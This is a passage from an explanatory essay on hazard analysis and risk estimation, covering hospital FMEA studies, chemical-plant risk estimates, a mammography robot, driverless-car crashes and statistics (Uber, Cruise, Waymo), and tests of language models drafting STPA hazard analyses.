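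Severity ratings also differed. Staff who reported an incident rated it as causing no harm or minor harm, while the teams mostly rated similar failures 5 to 7 out of 10. Both ratings could be right, because the person filing a report usually knows that the patient was fine, whereas the teams had to imagine what might follow and perhaps assumed the worst.

In the thesis, the correlations between the teams' scores and the reporters' ratings are −0.17 for severity (p = 0.42) and −0.09 for probability (p = 0.77). With no more than 15 failures to compare, these results are not evidence that the teams and reporters either agreed or disagreed. The article also calls the correlations not significant, but it gives the p-values as the correlations, so a reader could mistake 0.77 for strong agreement on probability.

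Shebl and colleagues recommend giving teams audits and incident reports to use alongside their experience. Letting the team finish its own list first would probably help, because people who begin with the reports may stop looking once they have covered them.

### Multiplying scores

The three FMEA scores, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually run from 1 to 10. Teams multiply them to get a risk priority number (RPN) and deal with the failures that have the highest RPNs first.

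A failure of the highest severity that almost never happens might have an RPN of 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. A minor failure that happens once or twice a year might also score 50 (2 × 5 × 5). The hospital would give both the same priority, although only the first could kill a patient.

The scores are only ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 2, but not five times worse in any defined sense. The hospital could relabel its worst severity as 20 without changing the order. The first failure would then have an RPN of 100, and the second would still have 50. The tie at 50 therefore came from the choice of labels, not from anything about the patients.

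The trust's own probability scale shows how much the multiplication distorts. A score of 3 means 1 in 15,000 events and a score of 8 means 1 in 8, so a failure scored 8 is nearly 1,900 times as likely as one scored 3, but its RPN is only 2.7 times as high. The scale also defines the scores by time, with 3 meaning once every year or two and 8 meaning once a week. That makes the failure scored 8 only 50 to 100 times as frequent, so the two definitions are inconsistent.

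Small changes can also have uneven effects. With severity listed first, scores of 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give an RPN of 192, but raising severity by one point increases the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

Changing the procedure doesn't remove the problem. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, found that different ways of scoring produced different priorities. McElroy, Khorzad and colleagues (2016) compared a simplified method with the traditional one and found that the simplified method separated the failures less clearly. Shebl and colleagues see no need to turn potential failures into numbers. They warn that a team trying to reduce an RPN may focus on lowering the number instead of improving patient safety.

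### One process, two lists

The two teams analysed the same process independently, so their results also show how repeatable such an analysis is. Only 17 failures were on both lists, about a third of each team's list. This overlap is low, but Shebl's figure of 17% understates it because the combined total of 100 counts every shared failure twice.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish they can't see. If Team 2's list is a fair sample of all possible failures, then Team 1 found 17 out of 50, or 34%, of them. Team 1 found 50 failures, so the total would be

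50 / 0.34 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), which leaves about 64 that neither found. The true number may be higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. It may also be lower, because the teams described failures at different levels of detail, which made some matches hard to recognise.

The scores differed even more than the lists:

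| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Staff don't understand or act on blood results | 84 | 280 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Highest RPN | 168 | 576 |
| Total for all 50 failures | 3,589 | 11,585 |

None of Team 1's top five priorities were among Team 2's top five. If the trust had acted on every failure with an RPN of 168 or more, it would have dealt with three failures from Team 1's list or 34 from Team 2's.

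For the blood results, Team 1 gave the failure a probability score of 3, meaning it happens every year or two, and Team 2 gave it 8, meaning it happens every week. Dividing the RPNs by these scores leaves 28 and 35, so the teams roughly agreed about severity and detection taken together. They mainly disagreed about how often the failure happens. Discussing RPNs would not have settled that, but a few months of observation on the wards could have.

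The teams agreed much more closely on how the process works. Both maps covered prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs. The main steps also matched a flowchart that Shebl had drawn after shadowing pharmacists for two weeks and watching nurses prepare the antibiotics. The differences between the maps reflected who was on each team. The team with the laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

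Shebl and colleagues distrust the scores but consider this mapping worthwhile because it brings different professions together to understand how care is delivered. The participants valued examining the whole process as a team.

Part of the analysis was soon out of date. Both teams had listed delays caused by the laboratory testing samples in batches. By 2008, new machines ran all day and electronic forms had replaced most of the handwritten ones, which removed that failure and made several others rarer. Shebl had hoped the teams would rescore their failures, but their workload and a merger of the trust prevented it.

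### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Professional risk analysts might be expected to agree more closely than hospital staff who had volunteered for an FMEA. The European project ASSURANCE (1998–2001) tested how closely such analysts agree by giving seven teams the same ammonia store to analyse. The teams came from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research institute TNO and the University of Bologna. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

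All seven teams identified the most important accidents, a better result than the hospital teams'. Six of them then estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. For a break between a delivery truck and the arm that unloads it, one team's estimate worked out to one accident every 270 years and another's to one every 6.7 million years.

Some of the disagreement was about plain facts. The teams had visited the site once and could send questions, but the plant's staff took little part in the analysis. For the same feed pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 m to 1,000 m. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table shows how many times higher the highest estimate was than the lowest:

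| Accident | First estimates | With shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break between ship and unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Break between truck and unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Shared facts, which anyone at the plant could have supplied, greatly narrowed the spread of estimates for the pipes. They narrowed it much less for ships and trucks. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the spread had fallen to one or two orders of magnitude except for the truck's unloading arm, but in their own figures the highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest for four of the 11 accidents.

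One team's estimate accounted for most of the remaining spread in the estimates for the truck's arm. The team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves during unloading, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure databases covered only the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. The project's report calls this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. That may be right, but a truck could believably drive off while still connected, and a database of broken arms would not include that accident. Nobody knows the true rate, so the exercise can't show whether the outlier was the worst estimate or the most complete one.

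The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. This supports Gleirscher and colleagues' argument, in the case of the welding robot, that people are better at ranking risks than at estimating their size. But the hospital teams got even the ranking wrong, so the argument doesn't hold everywhere.

Estimates of the consequences varied too. One team estimated that if a ship's tank ruptured and spilled cold ammonia onto the water, the gas could reach a lethal concentration up to 65 m away, while two others estimated 10 km. The teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Experiments would help more here than additional experts. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* reports that 21 modelling teams have since tested their models against field trials of another kind of release, in which the ammonia is liquefied under pressure.

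### A robot that holds patients for a mammogram

Hospital staff have also helped to analyse the hazards of MammoBot, a pair of robot arms that researchers at the University of York are developing to support patients during mammograms. A mammogram requires the patient to hold awkward positions, which some people with little upper-body strength can't do, and staff can't hold them up during the X-ray because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes the hazard analysis.

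A radiographer on the team mapped how screening works now, including the decision points and the checks on safety and comfort. Radiologists and people with relevant disabilities also contributed. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association explained the physical and psychological difficulties of getting into position, so the team added comfort checks and more opportunities for patients to speak up. The roboticists decided which tasks the arms could safely take over. The result was a diagram of eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

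Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then went through the diagram using SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. Its five guide words are omission, commission (doing something unprompted), early, late and value. Many of the serious hazards were mistimed actions, such as the arms moving before the system has confirmed the patient's posture. Others were wrong values, for example in the exposure settings. Problems at start-up were mostly technical, while later steps had more errors of timing and sequence. The team rated each hazard as high, medium, low or "annoyance" rather than multiplying scores.

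The STPA covered only unsafe actions by people. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or take the X-ray before the patient is steady. A patient might misunderstand an instruction, keep quiet about pain, or move away before the robot's arms have withdrawn. Patients encounter the robot only once every three years, so they have little chance to get used to it.

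Stefanakos and colleagues believe that either method alone would probably have missed hazards that the two found together. Their study can't test this because they used each method on a different part of the process, although STPA can also analyse software commands and the guide words can also be applied to a radiographer's actions. A fair comparison would need separate teams, each using one method on the whole process.

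The analysis changed the design on paper considerably. The researchers had started with 19 requirements. They tightened all of them and added eight more:

| Before the analysis | After |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands within a second | Respond only once start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready |
| Detect fatigue or discomfort with sensors | Also check on the patient before every X-ray and major movement |
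| Keep the posture accurate during the X-ray | Block the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready |
| No rule about resuming after an interruption | Check posture, planned movement and readiness again |

Thirteen of the 27 final requirements trace back to the guide words alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both.

The new rules should have their own hazard analysis. One makes the arms less rigid when the system detects discomfort, and another does so after a fault. This would help someone the arms are pressing too hard, but the robot is for people who can't hold themselves up, and a patient could slump or fall if the arms soften before a carer reaches them. Analysts would find this hazard by applying the guide word "early" to "reduce rigidity". The researchers present their requirements as a starting point for further checks through testing, simulation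 and eventually clinical trials.

So far, only one group has listed the hazards, working from a model of the process without data from real use. The antibiotic study suggests that a second group would produce a noticeably different list, and repeating the analysis with one would be cheap compared with a clinical trial.

Once the robot is in use, its records should be better than the trust's incident database. One of the tightened requirements is that the system log the time of every posture change, interruption, fault and confirmation, so the count won't depend on a busy nurse filling in a form. The log will still miss what the sensors can't detect, such as a patient who is in pain and doesn't mention it.

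## Driverless cars: prior judgment, road miles and hazards left out of the analysis

Road deaths are very rare per mile, which makes it difficult for records of past operation to replace judgment in a safety model for driverless cars. These cars should be the best case for relying on records, because each one records what its sensors detect on every trip, whereas hospital managers learn about most errors only if someone writes them down. A fleet of a few thousand cars also covers more miles in a week than most people drive in a lifetime.

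### What road miles can show

In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least that safe. The 95% bound used for the underwater vehicle gives the answer, with n clean miles in place of 20 safe missions:

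(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would invalidate the result. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they really cause 20% fewer deaths, it would take about 5 billion miles, and about 43 people would die during the test.

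Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million driverless miles without a reported injury would support the claim that driverless cars have an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers.

Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that the argument assumes neither the car nor its surroundings change. But Strigini accepts the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars released before they are proven safe would improve faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them.

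### Adding what experts believed beforehand

Experts usually know something about a car before it reaches the road. The Beta distribution used for the underwater vehicle can include that knowledge, but it requires a complete probability curve, and few experts could defend every part of one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. Experts state only their confidence, θ, that the death rate per mile is at or below an engineering goal, ε. The analyst considers every curve that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

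After n miles without a death, the worst-case confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula describes a case with only two kinds of car. Good cars are exactly as dangerous as the goal allows, and bad cars are just over the limit p, which makes them as hard as possible to tell from the good ones. If the bad cars were much more dangerous, a shorter clean run would be enough to tell the two kinds apart.

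Suppose the experts are 90% confident that a car causes at most one death per billion miles, so ε = 10⁻⁹. The limit p is the human rate, and the car has driven 100 million clean miles. A good car has a 90.5% chance of such a record and a bad one has a 33.6% chance:

0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.336) = 0.96

Classical statistics would require 275 million miles to reach 95%. But the result depends heavily on θ:

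| Experts' prior confidence | Confidence after 100 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 519 million |
| 50% | 73% | 297 million |
| 90% | 96% | 75 million |
| 95% | 98% | None |

The 100 million miles multiply the odds in the car's favour by only 2.7. Most of the 96% confidence comes from the experts' judgment before any road testing, and an expert who starts at 95% needs no road test. The method keeps the analyst from adding unjustified assumptions to the experts' statement, but it can't correct errors in that statement. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no number of clean miles will let the company claim a death rate below ε, because the experts gave no opinion about lower rates.

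The method works best when the reliability target is modest. Suppose a farm or factory vehicle is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 miles, and its developers aim for once in 10,000. If experts are 90% confident that it meets the developers' goal, it must drive about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the classical calculation.

With a goal 100 times safer than human drivers and 90% prior confidence that a car meets it, Zhao and colleagues need 69 million miles without a death to support a claim that the car matches the human death rate. If one person dies, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles. The worst case after a death is that cars meeting the goal are almost perfect, with one death per million billion miles, the lowest rate the researchers consider possible. A death is then very strong evidence that this car isn't one of them. If the experts could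 say that a car meeting the goal is no better than the goal, about 500 million miles would be enough. The lower limit on the death rate has no effect while there are no deaths, so an analyst could easily choose it carelessly, even though it can triple the required miles after a death.

### What could justify 90%?

Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of similar past systems, verified to a similar standard, turned out to be as safe as expected. If eight out of eight did, Laplace's rule would support a confidence of 9/10.

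Driverless cars have no such history. To count one earlier car as a success, we would need to know that it causes at most one death per billion miles, which takes about 3 billion miles without a death at 95% confidence. Eight such cars would need 24 billion miles. The evidence has to come from something simpler. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a separate safety system that monitors the main software and can stop the car. It doesn't need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and other industries have long experience with such devices.

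Verification can still miss a hazard, as it did with the welding robot's second operator. Uber's test car registered no faults on the night it killed a pedestrian, and consultants found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Experts who estimate θ therefore have to allow for hazards missing from the list, which Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category covers.

### What a software update does to the record

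Driverless car companies change their software often. Zhao and colleagues consider a new version of a car whose old version has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to support the human death rate. The number of further clean miles depends on how confident the experts are that the new version is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
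|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The new version needs 19 million miles of driving if the experts have even a 1% doubt that it is as safe as the old one. With 20% doubt, it needs more miles than the old version did starting from nothing. This is because the experts had been 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but have said only that the new one is probably no worse. That leaves a 20% chance that the update introduced a new danger, and the old version's clean miles are no evidence against that.

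An analyst could discard the old record, but would then need a new opinion about whether the new version meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues think it unwise to discard knowledge, though they see some value in comparing the results with and without the old record. A company that updates its cars every few weeks can't drive 19 million miles between updates, so it has to show that most changes can't affect safety, which again takes someone who knows the software.

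The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. The 1% or 20% doubt is then about the streets and the weather, which a local driver may judge better than a software engineer.

### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed account.

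The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software sorted objects into types and predicted their paths, partly from how each type usually moves. It predicted that people would cross at crosswalks, but elsewhere it could predict a crossing only if it recognised a pedestrian and tracked that person steadily. It never classified her as a pedestrian, instead switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and discarding her earlier positions each time. For most of that time, it therefore treated her as stationary or moving along the next lane.

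With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Its designers had made it wait one second before braking because they were worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to take over. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car slowed gently and hit her at 39 mph.

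The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their training included motorised dummies that did the same. But the operators' knowledge had not changed the software, whose design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigation (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

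Watching that stretch of road for an evening could have revealed more about this hazard than ten years of accident records, which showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there. When the city counted people there for a day in June 2018, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of road with no sidewalk, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. The central strip also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling people not to cross.

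Test operators also record how often they have to take control, and developers like to show that this number is falling. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on that trend. The Tempe case illustrates one possible reason. A single takeover for a pedestrian in the middle of the road could have pointed to the missing hazard, but an average gives it the same weight as a takeover for a badly parked van.

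Uber's group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in doing so. The group switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one so that it could test more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The software depended on an alert operator, but the company was making it harder for operators to stay alert, and nobody was specifically responsible for noticing this.

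Uber changed both the software and the organisation before it resumed testing in December 2018:

| Before the crash | After |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians expected to cross at crosswalks | Crossing anywhere is a possible goal |
| Earlier positions discarded when an object's type changes | Earlier positions kept |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | No delay, and hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |
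| Volvo's emergency braking off | Volvo's emergency braking on |
| One operator, up to 45 mph | Two operators, up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop |
| Head of operations also in charge of safety | Separate safety department under an experienced safety manager |

Removing the delay would have achieved little by itself. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the impact speed without the delay would have been about 35 mph. Uber also raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

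Uber reran the crash in simulation, and the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. This is good evidence that the company had fixed the fault, but the simulation tested only a hazard that was already known. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, which seems right, since a safety department can look for other hazards missing from the analysis.

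### San Francisco: a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

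*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The pullover was a safety function, like those of the welding robot's controller. The car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which clearing the lane may well be sensible. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning against the trapped pedestrian, and the car stopped because it could no longer move accurately.

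In STPA terms, "pull over" was an unsafe command that resulted from wrong feedback about what the car had hit. The design also left out collisions between other road users. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Braking immediately when she entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead, would still have avoided hitting her.

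Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They were right that this exact sequence was unlikely. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a road test of 10 million miles would have had a 10% to 63% chance of including at least one.

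Analysts could have identified the hazard without foreseeing the Nissan if they had defined it as a state of the system, "the car moves while a person is underneath". A person can get there in many ways, such as by falling off a bicycle or reaching for a dropped phone. A HAZOP team could have found the hazard by asking what else might be true when the car is about to pull over, and engineers could then have tested it with a dummy in a car park. Koopman makes the related point that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

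It's harder to say who was responsible for this analysis than in Uber's case. Cruise had a safety team, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, examined what the company had told officials and left its safety processes to people with technical expertise. Koopman notes that the engineering consultants also excluded those processes. The public record therefore doesn't show whether anyone had analysed a car pulling over after hitting a pedestrian, or who approved it. Koopman also suspects that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

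As in Tempe, people in operations had information that others needed. A contractor's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening. But Cruise's response team first classed the crash as minor, and the crisis team didn't get a clear message about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning.

Cruise did not stop its fleet to look for the cause. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days later, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall that followed covered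 950 units and updated the software that decides whether to pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023).

Koopman would have the car wait for a remote assistant before moving again after any collision. A stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for both. But in this case an assistant was connected within five seconds, so a short wait would have caused very little obstruction.

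### Waymo: a large record and a stopped school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a much longer record. Zhao and colleagues report that it had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation by 2020. By late 2025 it had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. Its published safety methods combine hazard analysis with simulation, road testing and internal review. In the company's published comparisons, its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

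At the national rates for human drivers, 100 million miles would result in about 77 injuries but only one death. A record of that length can therefore show a large difference in injuries but leaves the death rate uncertain. The comparison between driverless cars and human drivers also depends on using similar roads for both and on how many crashes human drivers never report, though serious injuries rarely go unreported.

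A bigger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 2 million miles daily. An event that happens once in 10 million to 100 million miles, as Cruise estimated for its crash, would then occur every 5 to 50 days on average. The fact that a hazard is "extremely rare" is therefore a poor reason to leave it out of the analysis of a fleet that size.

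Waymo's best-documented gap involved a common situation, meeting a stopped school bus. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

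The defect could make cars slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it, so the designers had evidently thought of school buses. In STPA's list of unsafe commands, this is a command that ends too soon. An analyst who asked only whether the car stops for a bus would have missed the defect.

Crash statistics would also have missed the school bus hazard. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query ...* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A company could therefore have an excellent crash record while its cars were driving past stopped school buses. This gap came to light before the company had reported any collision from it, but much of the evidence came from schools and a video. In Tempe and San Francisco, the gaps came to light only after a death and a severe injury, respectively.

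Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and filed a recall in December covering more than 3,000 vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate.

The update clearly did not end the problem, but it may have lowered the rate of violations even though most of them came afterwards. In an invented example, the cars meet 10,000 stopped buses before the update and pass 20 illegally, then meet 40,000 afterwards and pass 30 illegally. Sixty per cent of the violations come after the update, but the rate falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,333. To judge the update, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met as well as how many they passed illegally.

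Waymo's reply has the same weakness. The company says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

Waymo could get a better answer from its own recordings. If the cars stop correctly for about 3,000 school buses in a row, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A fleet of nearly 3,000 cars would probably meet that many buses within weeks during term, whereas a comparable estimate for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. Once someone had thought to count buses, the company could have run this check before the recall and again after the update. It would also have to repeat the check in each new city, because stop arms, lights and bus routes differ, and after any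 update that changes how the cars recognise a bus or decide when to move off.

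## Language models as hazard analysts

A company that updates its cars every few weeks should revisit its hazard analysis just as often, but few companies have enough analysts to do so. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can draft a hazard list in minutes. Recent tests suggest that they can do much of the risk specialist's work of systematically listing hazards, but are weaker at the domain expert's part, such as judging whether a driver could still avoid a crash. People are far from perfect at hazard analysis too, so it helps to look at their results first.

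### Twenty-one students and three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in Stuttgart analyse a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the aircraft system TCAS. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

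| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all real items that a search finds. They divided by the number of requirements that all the groups had reported, because nobody knows how many these systems need. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups reported the same requirement or, as seems more likely, the total includes duplicates. If it does, three groups with the same perfect list would each have scored 33%.

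The experiment supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more, but not their claim that it requires fewer resources. The experiment is small, with only three group results per method, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner develop STPA software.

Experience may matter as much as method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an experiment in which Jung and colleagues compared two kinds of fault tree, first with seven doctoral researchers as participants and then with eleven industry experts. The newer kind looked promising for people with little experience of fault trees. This result helps a company choose a notation, but it doesn't show how many more hazards an expert finds than a beginner.

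### What counts as a good result

Tests of language models often conflate three measures. The first is whether the output is well formed, for instance whether it covers all four of STPA's types of unsafe control action for every command. The second is whether the output agrees with a human analysis. The third, which matters most to anyone near the machine, is whether the hazards prove real in accidents, incidents or trials.

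A well-formatted hazard table can be full of hazards that could never happen. Comparing a model's hazards with those that people identified is more informative, but the model scores lower when it finds a hazard the people missed. Researchers rarely check hazards against reality because doing so requires records or experiments.

### A tool that helps to complete an STPA

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. A small system with 20 commands can have 80 ways for those commands to be unsafe and 320 scenarios that could lead to them. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built a tool to help with this (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025).

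Engineers still define the losses and hazards and draw the control diagram. The tool sends all of this, with a few worked examples, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and prompts it to list 50 unsafe commands. An engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. The tool then requests 50 scenarios in the same way. It can also suggest which hazards lead to which losses.

The test system was an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the *STPA Handbook*. Reviewers who knew STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe commands as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as wrong. They rated 49 of the 50 scenarios as correct and useful.

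That last figure is too high. The same handbook chapter mentions hazards of other systems, such as satellites and nuclear power plants, and the tool had passed these on to the model. As a result, 22 of the 50 scenarios were about other systems, and the reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. In one of them, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting data, which is irrelevant to the safety of wheel brakes. If these 22 are counted as not useful, the useful share falls from 98% to 54%. Even that may be too high, since none of the first five scenarios in the article mentions the brakes.

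The reviewers' ratings are opinions about each entry, so they can't show what the model left out. The test of links, by contrast, compared the model's answers with the handbook's human analysis. The two agreed on 66 of 75 pairs of hazards and losses, and in the other nine the model made a link that the handbook doesn't have. At least one of the nine was scored as the model's error but looks like the handbook's, because the handbook doesn't link the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a non-patient.

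The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen these examples in training. A company's new machine would be a harder test.

### Program code that owns the structure

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives the model less freedom. The tool starts from a short description of the system and, optionally, a "starter pack" of common losses, hazards and controllers for cars, aircraft, medical devices or industrial plants. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why none applies, and then write a safety constraint for each unsafe command.

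Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording, overconfident claims, missing links and standards that aren't on a reference list. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes the general argument that small, clearly defined steps are easier to hand to a model than an open-ended analysis, and easier for a person to check afterwards.

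The slots guarantee that the model covers every command in the control structure, but the model creates that structure itself. If the model leaves out the second operator of a welding robot, the code makes no slots for that person, and all eight checks can still pass.

Tetteh and colleagues tried five language models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, because no safety engineer has scored the analyses. Tetteh and colleagues call this the most important check still missing. So far, they have mainly shown that the output is well formed.

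When another model, DeepSeek-V3, returned cut-off answers for eight slots in the form, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and kept the reason in the log. "No answer" would be a safer label, because a reader of the finished table could easily take "not applicable" to mean that somebody had ruled those hazards out.

The tool can also ask a second model to analyse the same system and show where the two disagree. Its first version compared identifiers, and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The current version compares words. For two entries with word sets A and B, it calculates

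overlap = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B)

and counts a match above 0.4. Suppose one model writes "pump continues infusion after blockage" and the other writes "device keeps delivering drug when line is obstructed". The overlap is zero, although any nurse would see that they describe the same hazard. Compared with a method that estimates similarity of meaning, word matching missed 43 to 61 percentage points of the matches. An engineer who relies on it will spend much of the review on disagreements that don't exist.

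Language models are known to invent facts, but the tool's instructions seem to help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing made-up standards or skipping a type of unsafe command. By their scoring, 10% of the responses were fully safe with no special instructions, and 80% were fully safe with 21 rules written for hazard analysis. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

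### A gate for robot commands

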